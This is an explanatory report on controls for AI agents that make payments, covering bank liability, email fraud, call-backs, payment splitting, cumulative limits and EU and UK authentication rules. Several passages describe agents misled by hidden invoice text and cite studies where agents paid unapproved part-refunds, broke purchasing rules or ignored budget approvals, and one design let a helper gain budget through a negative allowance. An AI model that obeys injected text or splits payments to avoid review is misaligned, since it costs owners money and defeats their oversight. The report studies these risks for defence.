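A firm whose AI agent made a payment because of hidden text in an invoice would have trouble recovering its money. The firm gave the agent a log-in and told it to make payments, so the bank can argue that the firm authorised whatever the agent sent. The firm might reply that this payment went beyond the agent's authority. But if the bank's security procedure was reasonable and the bank followed it, the firm would be liable even for an unauthorised order. This is an inference from the rule applied in Patco and Choice Escrow, since neither case dealt with software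 that a company had put in charge of payments.

Payne's remark about shared passwords suggests a worse arrangement, in which a firm keeps dual control switched on at the bank but gives its agent both employees' log-ins to save time. The bank would receive two approvals and could show that it followed the agreed procedure. Anyone who took control of the agent could supply both approvals, so the firm would lose the protection of dual control but still face its legal consequences.

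Shifting the loss to the customer also didn't prevent the theft. Choice signed a waiver, received a specific warning and was offered dual control twice, but still judged the inconvenience greater than the risk. The rule gives customers a reason to accept a stronger check only if they take the risk seriously beforehand.

### Business email compromise and call-backs

The thieves in Patco and Choice Escrow impersonated the customer to the bank. In business email compromise, the fraudster instead poses as a supplier or a manager and persuades a real employee to send the money. The employee passes every log-in check because she is who she claims to be. Her company has authorised the payment, so the bank will not usually owe it a refund under Article 4A. Dual control also helps less, because both employees may be looking at the same false invoice.

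The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses averaging about $123,000 per complaint. Losses totaled $3.05 billion, up from $2.77 billion in 2024 and $2.95 billion in 2023. Only investment fraud cost more. Most of the money went by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026), which also notes that the figures cover only what victims reported. Complainants mentioned AI in 135 cases, with losses of $30 million, but many victims would have no way of knowing whether a fraudster had used it.

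Victims can sometimes recover the money if they act quickly. In 2025 an FBI team tried to stop 3,900 fraudulent transfers of various kinds and froze 58% of the $1.16 billion involved. In one case, a city government office in Oregon wired more than $6 million to an account the team had already flagged after an earlier fraud. The receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions. They turned out to be false, and the sending bank recalled the wire.

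The standard defence is a call-back, in which the payer checks payment details with the payee through a contact channel already known to be genuine. AFP, an American association for treasury staff, surveyed 465 corporate finance professionals in January 2026 and found that 74% of organisations had experienced actual or attempted business email compromise in 2025 (AFP, 2026). Nacha's *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026) puts the equivalent figure for 2024 at 63%.

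In the same survey, 94% of organisations said they verified transfer requests by calling an authorised contact on a number from their own records. This was the highest rated of the eight precautions AFP asked about, with 63% calling it very effective, compared with 52% for senior approval above a threshold. These ratings are the opinions of people who chose and run the controls. The survey does not compare losses between firms that make the calls and firms that don't, which would be difficult because nearly all say they make them.

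The better argument for call-backs is that the fraudster usually controls the email but not the supplier's phone. The benefit disappears if the employee takes the number from the email. One respondent said staff did this after someone posing as a client sent new bank details, and the fraudster confirmed them. The firm kept its money only by luck. Its system failed to update the details properly, so the first payment went to the right account, and a later wire bounced because the fraudster's account couldn't accept wires. At another firm, a scammer took over a supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices that went through "all approval steps".

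Call-backs are worth their cost even if they prevent few frauds. If a call costs $10 in staff time and always exposes a false request, it pays for itself when more than one in 12,300 changes of bank details would otherwise cause a loss equal to the FBI average. A small firm that stands to lose $3,000 would break even at one in 300. If calls expose only half the false requests, the fraud rate must be twice as high to break even.

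The bank can also call its customer, as Ocean Bank began doing after the Patco thefts. The bank paid the first stolen transfer the day after the thief entered it, so a phone call on 7 May might have saved all the money. Patco easily recognised the fraud once it knew about the payments.

When a fixed rule puts an agent's payment on hold because the supplier's account details have changed, the agent can draft the questions for the call to the supplier. The phone number should come from a supplier record that the firm created before the change request arrived and that the agent cannot edit. If the agent takes the number from the latest email, the call may well go to the fraudster.

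## Payments split to stay under a limit

Ocean Bank's $1 threshold made Patco's staff answer the same questions for every payment. A firm that wants to avoid this with its AI agent will usually set a higher threshold, such as $100, so that the owner doesn't have to review every $12 subscription. But anyone who can instruct the agent can then avoid the owner's review by having it send $99 several times, which is called payment splitting. Governments have dealt with payment splitting for decades because they check large cash deposits and purchases more closely than small ones.

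### The $10,000 cash report

American banks must report cash transactions over $10,000 to the government. A man with $18,000 in cash might try to avoid the report by depositing $9,000 at one branch in the morning and $9,000 at another in the afternoon. This should fail because, under FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of a manual for bank examiners, the bank must add up cash deposits at all its domestic branches during one business day and treat them as a single transaction if it knows they are for the same person. Weekend deposits count towards the next business day, so he can't split the money between Saturday and Monday either.

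The total resets each day, however, so someone can deposit $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday without passing $10,000 on either day. Congress made this kind of evasion a crime, known as structuring. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids anyone to make a bank miss a report, or try to, in order to evade the reporting rules. Someone who splits $18,000 for that reason commits an offence even if he earned the money honestly, while a shopkeeper who banks $9,000 every evening because that is what she takes in a day does not. FindLaw's text of the law gives a maximum of five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, such as a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

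The $10,000 limit relies on a running total to catch simple evasion and on the threat of prison to deter more complex evasion. That threat does not deter software, so a firm that sets a limit for its own agent has to depend much more on the running total.

To total a customer's cash transactions correctly, a bank has to know whose money is involved. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces these rules, has issued guidance on when to combine the cash transactions of separate businesses with one owner. An earlier ruling concerned someone who owned three companies and regularly used one company's account to pay the others' expenses. A bank can also combine transactions that should stay separate. If 20 employees cash their pay cheques on the same Friday, more than $10,000 may leave their employer's account in cash. The FDIC decided in 1992 that the bank need not report this, because each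 employee is acting for himself, according to Wolters Kluwer's *General rule and definitions*.

An agent's spending limit can miss split payments or treat unrelated payments as one. A fraudster with five bank accounts looks like five payees, and five unrelated purchases from sellers on one online marketplace may look like one large purchase.

### Bunching below a limit

To study how people react to a limit, economists count payments on either side of it. If a $100,000 limit made no difference, there would be about as many contracts at $99,000 as at $101,000. An excess just below the limit is called bunching.

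Bunching just below a limit does not prove splitting, because a buyer can also get under the limit by reducing a single purchase. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, give the example of a Colombian official with a limit of $7,112 who needs something that should cost $7,250. He can legally set the estimate at $6,900, or illegally split the purchase into two parts of $4,000 each.

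The clearest evidence of harm comes from the Czech Republic. In July 2006 it began letting public bodies choose which companies to invite to bid on contracts with an estimated value below new limits, provided they invited at least five. Officials made the estimates themselves. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017), Palguta and Pertold compared contract values before and after the reform and found bunching just below the new limits. Their 2015 draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, covers more than 45,000 procurements from 2005 to 2010 and puts the excess at 1,364 contracts, about 11% of those awarded under the new procedure. In the band just below the limit, the number of contracts rose by 156% for construction, 182% for services and 113% for goods.

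Palguta and Pertold checked whether this was harmful by looking at who won the contracts. Czech companies could then issue bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper, so an official could secretly own part of a company he hired. After the reform, the chance that a construction contract just below the limit went to a company with untraceable owners roughly tripled, a rise of about three percentage points. Relative to the official estimate, these companies' final prices just below the limit were 8.9 percentage points higher than other firms' in construction and 6.3 points higher in services. Neither difference was significant for goods.

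Hidden ownership is indirect evidence of corruption, since it doesn't prove that any one contract was corrupt. But convenience is a poor explanation for choosing companies with hidden owners, because an official who only wants to avoid paperwork has no reason to prefer them.

### When fewer checks worked better

American federal purchases also bunched just below a limit, with better results. Carril (2022), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, studied contracts from 2006 to 2016. Officials could buy using informal quotations below $100,000. Above that, they generally had to write an evaluation plan and score formal proposals, and unsuccessful bidders could protest. When the government raised the limit to $150,000 for the 2011 financial year, the bunching moved to the new limit.

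Carril tested whether officials were splitting contracts, for example by buying $120,000 of equipment in contracts of $100,000 and $20,000. If they were, the bunching should have largely disappeared among offices that dealt with a supplier only once in the year, but it barely changed. A higher limit should also have reduced the number of contracts, because officials would no longer need to divide them. Instead, he estimates that the higher limit led to about 4,100 more contracts a year and more than $500 million in extra annual spending. The old limit had made officials shrink some purchases and give up others.

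Federal rules forbid splitting purchases, but it does happen. Carril notes that suspected splitting often triggers audits, citing examples at the housing and veterans' affairs departments. Such audits can establish what a particular office did, but they are a poor guide to how common splitting is because they begin with a suspicion.

Contracts that no longer went through the heavier procedure after 2011 had cost overruns $2,800 (32%) lower and delays 5.7 days (7%) shorter than similar contracts had before. Overruns and delays measure how smoothly a contract ran, not whether the purchase was a good one, but in a sample of IT projects Carril found that they agreed with managers' ratings of the results. Using a model of how officials bargain with suppliers, he estimates that the heavier procedure cost an average of $12,800 per contract, and that officials acting in the government's interest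 handled more than 82% of purchases. On those estimates, the best limit for the government would have been $345,000.

Studies from two other countries also suggest that discretion can be worth its risks. *Discretionary Procurement Flexibilization* (Castro Mendez, Yarygina and Villalba Ortega) found that purchasing became faster when Chile gave its officials more freedom during the pandemic. Unit prices rose in larger contracts but stayed stable in smaller ones. *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues) found that a large increase in discretionary procedures in Italy brought only a minimal increase in awards linked to corruption.

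In Carril's model, a limit should be high where most buyers are trustworthy and low where many are not, which could reconcile these results with the Czech ones. This rule is harder to apply to an agent, because one that has bought sensibly for months can start to act like a dishonest buyer as soon as it follows hidden text in an invoice. It can then make many small payments before anyone notices.

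### What a small payment is worth checking

The case for leaving small payments alone rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose an approval takes $2 of the owner's time, one payment in 500 is bad, and her catch rate is 50%, meaning that she refuses half of the bad payments she sees. Checking a payment of A dollars then saves an average of

0.5 × 0.002 × A.

This exceeds $2 only when A is more than $2,000. Checking $20 payments would cost her a hundred times what it saved.

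The calculation holds only if each payment is a separate risk. If 50 payments of $99 are part of the same fraud, the amount at stake is $4,950, and a check that stops the series early is well worth $2. A $100 threshold would not trigger a check, because each payment is below it. Nor does the threshold limit the total loss, because the agent can keep sending $99 payments.

A cumulative limit caps the total an agent can pay over a period or to one payee without approval. With a limit of $300 a week, three payments of $99 go through, but a fourth needs approval because it would bring the total to $396. The most the owner can lose that week without approving a payment is $300. European rules for small online payments similarly combine a limit on each payment with a cumulative limit.

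### How different limits compare

The table shows what would happen if an agent tried to send 50 payments of $99 in one day under various rules, each used alone.

| Rule | Sent before anyone is asked | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Approval at $100 or more | $4,950 | A genuine $120 order |
| $300 a week in total | $297 | A busy week of ordinary shopping |
| $300 a week per payee, with five payees | $1,485 | Several genuine orders from one shop |
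| Random review of 5% of payments | $1,736 on average | One genuine payment in 20 |
| Approval of the first payment to each new payee | Nothing to a new payee, $4,950 to a known one | Every new supplier |

A $300 weekly limit that resets at midnight on Sunday lets an agent spend $300 just before midnight and another $300 just after. A rolling limit prevents this by always counting the previous seven days. The owner's losses can still grow until she checks her statement. If she reads it every 30 days, an agent under a rolling $300 limit can spend the full amount five times between readings, for a total of $1,500. A rolling limit can also delay legitimate purchases for longer. An agent that spends $300 on a Friday can't buy anything until the following Friday, whereas a calendar limit would let it buy again on Monday.

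**Limits on the total paid to each payee** suit a firm whose agent pays the same few suppliers, because each limit can fit that supplier's usual bills. On their own, they are weak against a thief with many accounts. The thief who robbed Patco, for example, sent the money to many people the company had never paid. The firm also needs an overall limit, because the total the agent can send grows with each payee it adds.

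**New payees.** Requiring a person to approve each new payee is the most direct defence against a thief who splits payments to stay under a limit, but it produces many requests. *SARC* (2026) describes a simulated purchasing agent that needs approval for orders above €50,000 and a review of every first-time supplier. In the simulation, 13.5% of orders go to first-time suppliers, while the assumed distribution of order sizes puts only about 2.7% above €50,000. The supplier rule would therefore produce about five times as many reviews as the amount rule. These proportions are assumptions, and a firm with settled suppliers would see far fewer supplier reviews.

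Reviewing only the first payment to a payee also leaves room for fraud. A fraudster can have the agent send $5 to a new account, wait for the owner to approve the small sum, and then collect $99 at a time as a known payee. A low cumulative limit for a payee's first month would reduce the losses. *AESP* (2026), a proposed set of payment controls for agents, has the owner review an agent's first payment under each spending policy. If one policy covers ten suppliers, the owner would review a payment to only one of them.

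The more payments a series contains, the more likely a random review is to include at least one of them. If the software holds 5% of payments at random, the owner would see a single fraudulent payment of $4,950 only one time in 20, but she would see at least one of 50 smaller payments 92% of the time. Splitting helps an agent stay under a threshold but makes a random review more likely. However, in an unlimited series of $99 payments, an average of 19 would go through before the first review, costing $1,881. If the owner refuses only half of the bad payments she reviews, an average of 39 would go through before the first refusal, costing $3,861. Random review therefore works better alongside a cumulative limit than in place of one.

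A firm can also search past payments for signs of splitting. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026), a study of Colombian public purchasing, looked for pairs of small purchases of similar goods by the same public body within 45 days. Among purchases far below the limit, where officials had little reason to split them, 2.0% had a matching purchase from the same supplier. The share was 0.6 percentage points higher just below the limit. Splitting therefore explained little of the bunching there, and most pairs that such a search finds will be ordinary repeat orders.

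The same study found that officials could get past the limit more simply by enlarging a contract after awarding it, which Colombian law allows by up to half the contract's value. They enlarged 48.9% of the contracts just below the limit, compared with 44.1% of those just above it. An agent could do much the same by ordering a $95 service and later accepting a $40 extra. A running total catches this only if it counts all the money that leaves the account, not just the original orders.

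### Keeping the total accurate

A cumulative limit works only if the software updates the total before it checks the next payment. If an agent sends 50 payments at once, each under the limit, and the software checks each one against a total that is still zero, all 50 will pass. To prevent this, the software has to reserve the money for each payment before sending it, as a bank does when it approves a card purchase.

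Agents that delegate work create a similar problem. If an agent with a $300 limit starts three helpers and each gets its own $300, the group can spend $1,200. *Concordat* (2026), a design for controlling groups of agents, avoids this by subtracting each helper's allowance from the budget of the agent that started it. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $300 could have given a helper an allowance of minus $100 and ended up with $400. That version also let agents keep running after they had used up their dollar budget. The developers fixed both faults in the next release.

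### Do AI agents split payments?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often AI agents split payments on their own initiative when a limit blocks their task, though a few have measured something close to this.

The closest evidence on split payments involves refunds. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) asked customer-service agents for an immediate $1,200 refund while software blocked any single refund above $500. The agents were supposed to refer the request to a person and pay nothing. In 9 of 60 runs, the agent instead paid $500, which the customer had not agreed to accept as a substitute. None of the nine then sent the rest, although the block would not have stopped further payments of $500 and $200. Agents made the same part-payment in 6 of another 60 runs, where no software enforced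 the limit, so the block was probably not the only cause. Stettler and colleagues work for the company that sells the control they were testing, but these part-payments count against their product's results.

Agents sometimes break purchasing rules openly. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models an environmental rule for purchases over $1,000 and asked them to choose a toner cartridge supplier from a list of five. The suppliers that met the rule cost nearly twice as much as the others. The models often recommended a cheaper supplier to save money or meet a deadline, and they mentioned the rule in 96% of these violations. Because the models had to pick one supplier, the experiment could not show whether they would have split the order to stay under $1,000. The violations are still a good reason to enforce a limit in the payment software as well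 as stating it in the agent's instructions.

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes an agent that was running short of computing budget and needed the finance department's approval for a transfer from another team. The agent respected this limit. It cut its own team's services, applied for an extension and left the task unfinished. In another run with the same obstacle, an agent did not respect the limit. The study presents these runs as illustrations and does not estimate how common either response is.

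Outsiders can also push an agent into breaking financial rules. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on agents in 31 simulated financial settings, including payments and anti-money-laundering checks. The attacks' average success rates ranged from 6.7% against the most resistant model to 50% against the least resistant. The paper groups its results by business type and attack type, so it gives no separate rate for payment splitting.

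### Evasion, or just finishing the job

Suppose an owner must approve any payment over $100, and she asks her agent to buy five desk lamps at $70 each. The agent places five orders because the lamps are going to five employees' homes. It would have done the same without a threshold, so this is not evasion, even though the agent never asked for approval to spend $350. Now suppose the lamps are all going to one office. The agent tries to order them together, the software blocks the payment because nobody has approved it, and the agent then orders them one at a time. That looks much more like evasion, because the agent changed only the size of each payment, which was what had triggered the check.

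Even then, the agent may not have been trying to avoid the owner. If the only reason given for the refusal was "maximum $100 per order", the agent could have taken it as a technical restriction, much as a shopper might pay in two taps when a card machine rejects a large contactless payment. Under American law, whether this counted as structuring would depend on its purpose. A firm can seldom establish an agent's purpose with confidence, but with a cumulative limit it doesn't need to. In both versions of the story, the agent needs the owner's confirmation to buy the fifth lamp, because it would take the week's spending from $280 to $350.

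If the lamps are going to five homes, she can approve the last one and perhaps raise the weekly limit. If the agent split an order that the software had just refused, she should check its other recent purchases and change the refusal message to say that the whole purchase needs her approval. After a refusal, the software can also hold any further payment to the same shop until she has answered the original request.

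## Europe's strong customer authentication: when the payer must confirm

Europe has the largest legal confirmation requirement in payments. Since September 2019, people in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) have normally had to prove their identity with two independent factors when they pay electronically. This is called strong customer authentication. Banks may skip it for certain payments, including small ones up to a cumulative limit, and must report how much fraud occurs with and without it.

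### Two factors and a code for one payment

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the detailed rules. The two factors must come from different categories, which are the same three as in the American guidance: knowledge, possession and physical traits. A registered phone and a fingerprint therefore qualify, but a password and a PIN don't. The factors must also be independent, so that defeating one doesn't compromise the other.

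A successful check produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once. The payer often doesn't see the code because her banking app sends it in the background.

For online payments, the bank must also show the payer the amount and the payee, and tie the authentication code to both. This is called dynamic linking. Suppose a tenant in Lyon approves a €640 payment to her landlord. If malware replaces the landlord's account number with a thief's, the code no longer matches the payment and the bank has to reject it. The same happens if the amount changes to €6,400, or even to €641. She would have to approve the new payment from the start.

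Dynamic linking doesn't help if the payment details are already wrong when the agent's owner approves them. If the agent takes a fraudster's account number from hidden text in an invoice, the owner's phone will show that account and produce a valid code for paying it, and the bank will make the payment she approved.

One code can also cover a batch of payments, such as a week's bills that an agent collects for its owner to approve together. The code must then be specific to the total and to the payees. Read literally, this rule doesn't tie the code to each payee's share, so moving €200 from one payee's share to another's would change neither the total nor the list of payees. A careful bank would also tie the code to the individual amounts and show them to the payer.

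### When a bank may skip the check

The exemptions are optional, so a bank can still ask for confirmation when one applies. A bank that skips confirmation is liable if the payment turns out to be unauthorised, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*.

| Payment | Limit on skipping the check |
|---|---|
| Contactless, in a shop | €50 each, and either €150 in total or five payments since the last check |
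| Small online payment | €30 each, and either €100 in total or five payments since the last check |
| To a payee on the customer's trusted list | No amount limit, but she must authenticate to create or change the list |
| Recurring | Same amount and same payee, after she authenticates the first payment |
| Transport fare or parking fee at an unattended machine | No amount limit |
| Between a customer's own accounts at one bank | No amount limit |
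| Through a dedicated corporate payment system | No amount limit, but regulators must accept its security as equivalent |
| Online payment that the provider rates as low-risk | Up to €100, €250 or €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate |

The counter for small online payments guards against payment splitting, but it permits slightly more than its headline figure because it adds up only the earlier payments, not the one under way. If an agent makes a series of €30 payments, the counter stands at €90 before the fourth, which can go ahead, and at €120 before the fifth, which needs confirmation. The agent can therefore spend €120 without the owner's confirmation. A provider that counts payments instead of euros could let through six, worth €180, because the limit of five also covers only earlier payments.

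Unlike a weekly limit, this counter resets only when the payer next authenticates. As the rule is worded, that authentication doesn't have to cover the small payments. If she approves a €200 train ticket on Tuesday, the counter returns to zero even if she knows nothing about the four €30 purchases before it. An agent that regularly asks her to approve larger purchases would therefore keep renewing its allowance for small ones. The approval screen could address this by also listing the payments made since her last approval.

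The exemption for recurring payments requires a fixed amount, so it covers a €45 gym membership but not an electricity bill that is €81 one month and €94 the next. The trusted list can cover both. But once the electricity company is on the list, a €9,400 payment is exempt as well as a €94 one, so anyone using the list for an agent needs a separate cap. The list does give some protection against false invoices, because adding a new account to it requires authentication.

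Fraud on transfers to trusted payees was low in 2024, at about 0.004% of their value, but higher than the 0.001% for all credit transfers, according to the EBA and ECB. One possible reason it was higher is that a fraudster who persuades a victim to add his account to her trusted payees can receive several payments after deceiving her once.

### Larger payments, as long as fraud stays low

The low-risk exemption, formally called transaction risk analysis, allows a provider to skip confirmation for larger payments only while its own fraud rate is low enough. The European Commission set these maximum rates:

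| Largest online payment without confirmation | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The provider calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of fraudulent online payments over 90 days by the value of all its online payments of that type, including those that customers confirmed. Fraud counts even if the provider recovers the money.

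Suppose a card provider handles €2 billion of online payments in 90 days, of which €1 million is fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, so it can use the exemption for payments up to €250. A customer who buys €180 boots on her usual phone may not have to confirm the payment. She would have to confirm if the provider's software detected a problem such as malware, an unfamiliar device or unusual spending. She would also have to confirm a €320 coat, because it is over the limit. To qualify for the €500 band, the provider would have to cut its fraud to €200,000.

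Now suppose fraud rises to €1.4 million and the rate to 0.07%. The provider must immediately tell its regulator how it plans to bring the rate down. If the rate stays above 0.06% for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop using the exemption for payments between €100 and €250. It can still use the exemption for payments up to €100, where the limit is 0.13%, and can return to the €250 band after one quarter at or below 0.06%.

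This gives the provider a reason to reduce fraud, since fewer confirmations make shopping easier for its customers. However, the limit applies to the average fraud rate across all online payments, so a low rate in one group can offset a high rate in another. The original €1 million of fraud might consist of €450,000 on €1.5 billion of confirmed payments and €550,000 on €500 million of exempt ones. The exempt payments would then have a fraud rate of 0.11%, well above the 0.06% limit, but the provider would still qualify. The provider has to record the rate for each exemption separately, so a regulator could find the problem by asking for those records.

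A bank or a large agent company could use a similar rule to decide how much its agents may spend without approval. The rule wouldn't work for a small firm. If a firm's agent makes 300 payments averaging €80 in a quarter, it spends €24,000, and a 0.13% limit allows only €31 of fraud. One bad €80 payment would put the firm at 0.33%, and a quarter with none would be very weak evidence that the agent is safe.

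### Britain drops its fixed contactless limits

Britain kept the European system when it left the EU but has since moved further from fixed limits. The old rules capped a contactless card payment at £100 and required a PIN after £300 or five taps, according to Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped*. The FCA removed both limits on 19 March 2026. Linklaters' *FCA lays groundwork for scrapping contactless limit* (2025) explains that the replacement exempts contactless payments when the risk of fraud is low, which providers assess using factors such as the payer's normal behaviour.

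Financial Institutions News' *FCA removes contactless limit requirement* (2025) reports that 84% of public respondents to the FCA's consultation opposed the change, while the 19 industry respondents generally supported it. Consultation respondents aren't a representative sample, but both groups worried about crime. The FCA replied that most objections assumed providers would raise their limits, which it did not expect them to do.

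That expectation seems to have been right at first. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, told customers in *Contactless cards information* that most of them would see no immediate change. Providers that use the new freedom have to watch their fraud figures, because a significant rise could indicate that their payments no longer qualify, according to Lewis Silkin's *Contactless payments FCA updates payments services approach document* (2026). The FCA also wants providers to consider letting customers set their own limits.

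Fraud figures for the months since the change do not appear to be available yet. If most banks have kept the old limits, the figures will be of little use for judging the effect of higher ones.

### Fraud with and without strong authentication

Payment fraud in the EEA rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, or about 0.002% of the value of all payments. The EBA and ECB break the figures down by payment type. In the table, e-money means stored balances such as those in some digital wallets.

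| 2024 | Credit transfers | Card payments | E-money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of fraud | €2.5 billion | €1.3 billion | About €0.1 billion |
| Fraud as a share of payments | 0.001% | 0.033% | 0.018% |
| Share of value with strong authentication | 77% | 64% | 70% |
| Fraud rate without it, compared with the rate with it | Lower | Twice as high within the EEA, three times as high outside | Higher |
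| Share of losses borne by customers | 85% | 38% | 26% |

The card figures look like good evidence for confirmation, and newer figures from Cyprus are similar. In the second half of 2025, the fraud rate for card payments without strong authentication was nearly three times the rate for those with it by value, and almost four times by number of payments, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026).

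For credit transfers, however, fraud was more common with strong authentication than without it. The EBA and ECB attribute this to differences between the payments, since banks tend to authenticate larger and riskier transfers, while the exempt ones include money that people move between their own accounts. Similar differences between card payments could make confirmation look more effective than it is.

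A calculation shows how large this effect could be. In 2024 the fraud rate was 0.007% for card payments made in person and 0.091% for those made online. Suppose authentication had no effect on either rate, but that 80% of authenticated spending took place in person, compared with 50% of the rest. The rate with authentication would be

0.8 × 0.007% + 0.2 × 0.091% = 0.024%,

and the rate without it would be

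0.5 × 0.007% + 0.5 × 0.091% = 0.049%.

Unauthenticated payments would have twice the fraud rate even though authentication did nothing. The 80% and 50% are invented, so this shows only that a gap of that size could arise without any benefit from authentication, not that the real gap did.

Comparisons with the rest of the world have a similar problem. Card fraud was 17 times as common when the payee's bank was outside the EEA as for domestic payments. In its press release, the EBA (2025) treats this as confirmation that the European requirement works, since other countries often have no such requirement. But payments to banks outside the EEA had much higher fraud rates even when the payer used strong authentication. Something else must make these payments riskier, and the EBA suggests in the full report that weak cooperation between payment firms in different countries may be part of the reason.

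Comparing online card payments with one another is more informative. Those exempted as low-risk had a fraud rate of 0.08% to 0.09% in 2024, close to the 0.091% average for all online card payments. The providers' software may therefore be fairly good at choosing payments that don't need confirmation, although payments to riskier countries push up the average. Payments exempted for being small had a slightly higher rate of 0.10% to 0.11%.

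A better test of confirmation would compare similar payments at a provider before and after it lost an exemption. Comparing payments just below €30 with those just above would be less reliable, because a thief with a stolen card number can choose to spend €29. The EBA and ECB suspect that fraudsters exploit small payments this way.

Strong authentication probably does prevent a good deal of fraud with stolen card numbers, but the published rates can't establish how much.

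### Fraud that the payer confirms

In most credit transfer fraud, the victim now makes the payment. Deceiving the payer accounted for 65% of losses in 2023 and 74% in 2024. By these shares, losses from this kind of fraud grew from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, while losses from other credit transfer fraud fell from about €0.7 billion to €0.65 billion.

The trend continued in the second half of 2025. Cyprus Mail reports that the value of fraudulent transfers in the euro area rose by about 15% from a year earlier, while card fraud fell slightly. These figures would fit a shift by criminals to deception because authentication had made stolen details less useful. But scams could also have grown for other reasons, such as easier contact with victims through social networks, so the figures don't prove that one kind of fraud replaced the other.

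Customers bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion in transfer losses that payment firms recorded in 2024. Their share was more than 80% in most countries, but in Austria payment firms bore about 40% of the losses. The EBA and ECB suggest that customers' large share may be partly because some countries treat every payment made with strong authentication as authorised by the customer. They say authentication doesn't automatically establish authorisation, since a fingerprint proves who approved a payment but not that the person validly agreed to it.

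Confirmation can leave a deceived customer worse off. Her bank is liable if it skips the check and a thief uses her account, but if she approves a payment to a fraudster, the bank can use the record of her approval to refuse a refund. An agent's owner faces the same risk when she approves a false invoice the agent has prepared.

### Can an agent authenticate for its owner?

The 2018 regulation contains no provisions for AI agents, but the simplest arrangement fits easily within its rules. The agent prepares the payment, and the owner checks the amount and payee on her phone and approves the payment with her fingerprint.

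The European Commission's regulation probably doesn't allow an agent to approve a payment with the customer's credentials, although courts have yet to settle the question. She could give the agent her password and access to the phone that receives her codes, but the regulation requires banks to ensure that only she is associated with her credentials, and to guard against their disclosure or copying. The two factors would also no longer be independent, just as two employees' approvals aren't when one agent holds both log-ins. The law firm Osborne Clarke's briefing *Agentic Payments* (March 2026) lists strong authentication among the unresolved issues for agents, along with liability and how to classify the service. At that time, agent payments in the EU were still pilots.

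European law already allows licensed firms to start payments from a customer's bank account. The bank must let such a firm use the bank's authentication procedures, so the firm can send the customer to her bank's approval screen. The firm can't approve the payment for her. A company whose agent starts transfers from customers' accounts may need the same kind of licence.

Some companies might try to avoid the check by treating an agent's purchases as merchant-initiated payments, which fall outside the requirement. Only the payee starts these payments, under a mandate the customer has already confirmed with strong authentication. For example, a customer might authorise a pet shop to send food every month and charge her card for whatever it costs. The shop starts each of those payments, even if her agent found the shop and arranged the subscription. If the agent instead orders food when supplies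 run low, the payment starts on the customer's side, so it shouldn't count as merchant-initiated.

Payment firms have some incentive to classify payments as outside the authentication requirement. Merchant-initiated payments made up 22% of online card payments without strong authentication in 2024, and their fraud rate was 0.12% to 0.15%, above the online average. Firms reported another 26% as outside the requirement for other reasons. The EBA and ECB consider that share too high and want further investigation into whether firms are applying the rules correctly.

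An agent could pay without fresh approval under the ordinary exemptions, but each has drawbacks. The small-payment allowance soon runs out. The provider decides whether to apply the low-risk exemption, and its software might well flag an agent that shops at 4 a.m. from a foreign server. A trusted list works for regular bills if the agent's own software caps the amounts.

A business, unlike a consumer, could use a dedicated corporate system. Fraud on exempt transfers through these systems was about 0.0001% of their value. But that figure comes from businesses' existing payment processes and may not hold for an agent that reads invoices from strangers.

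### The new Payment Services Regulation

The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would replace much of this law. Negotiators reached a political deal on it in November 2025, and the member states' ambassadors approved the deal on 22 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The law firm Dudkowiak says the European Parliament's economic committee recommended approval without amendments and urged adoption by September. When Sartor and Orban wrote *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026* (2026), the full Parliament's vote and formal adoption were still to come, and they expected publication in the second half of the year.

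The regulation will enter into force 20 days after publication, and its main rules will apply 21 months later. Its rules on payee name checks will apply six months after that. If the regulation is published in December 2026, the main rules will apply from around October 2028. Until then, companies that offer agent payments in the EU have to work within the existing requirement and its exemptions.

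The most relevant change is how banks will have to respond to suspicious payments. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* describes stronger duties to monitor payments, including in real time for instant transfers, and a link between failing to monitor and having to refund the customer. A bank that failed to monitor a payment would find it harder to avoid a refund just by showing that the customer approved it with a fingerprint.

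## Britain's bank transfer scams: name checks, warnings, delays and refunds

Europe's two-factor check confirms who approved a payment, so it doesn't stop scams in which a fraudster persuades the account holder to approve one. For example, a man might send £8,000 to a "safe account" because a caller claims to be from his bank. He sees the amount and confirms the payment with his own phone and fingerprint. Britain calls this an authorised push payment (APP) scam. Consumers there lost £460 million to such scams in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees Britain's payment networks.

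British banks added controls that give the payer new information or more time, rather than a second request to confirm, which would have achieved little with these victims. Since October 2024, a refund rule has required payment firms to bear much of the loss when those controls fail.

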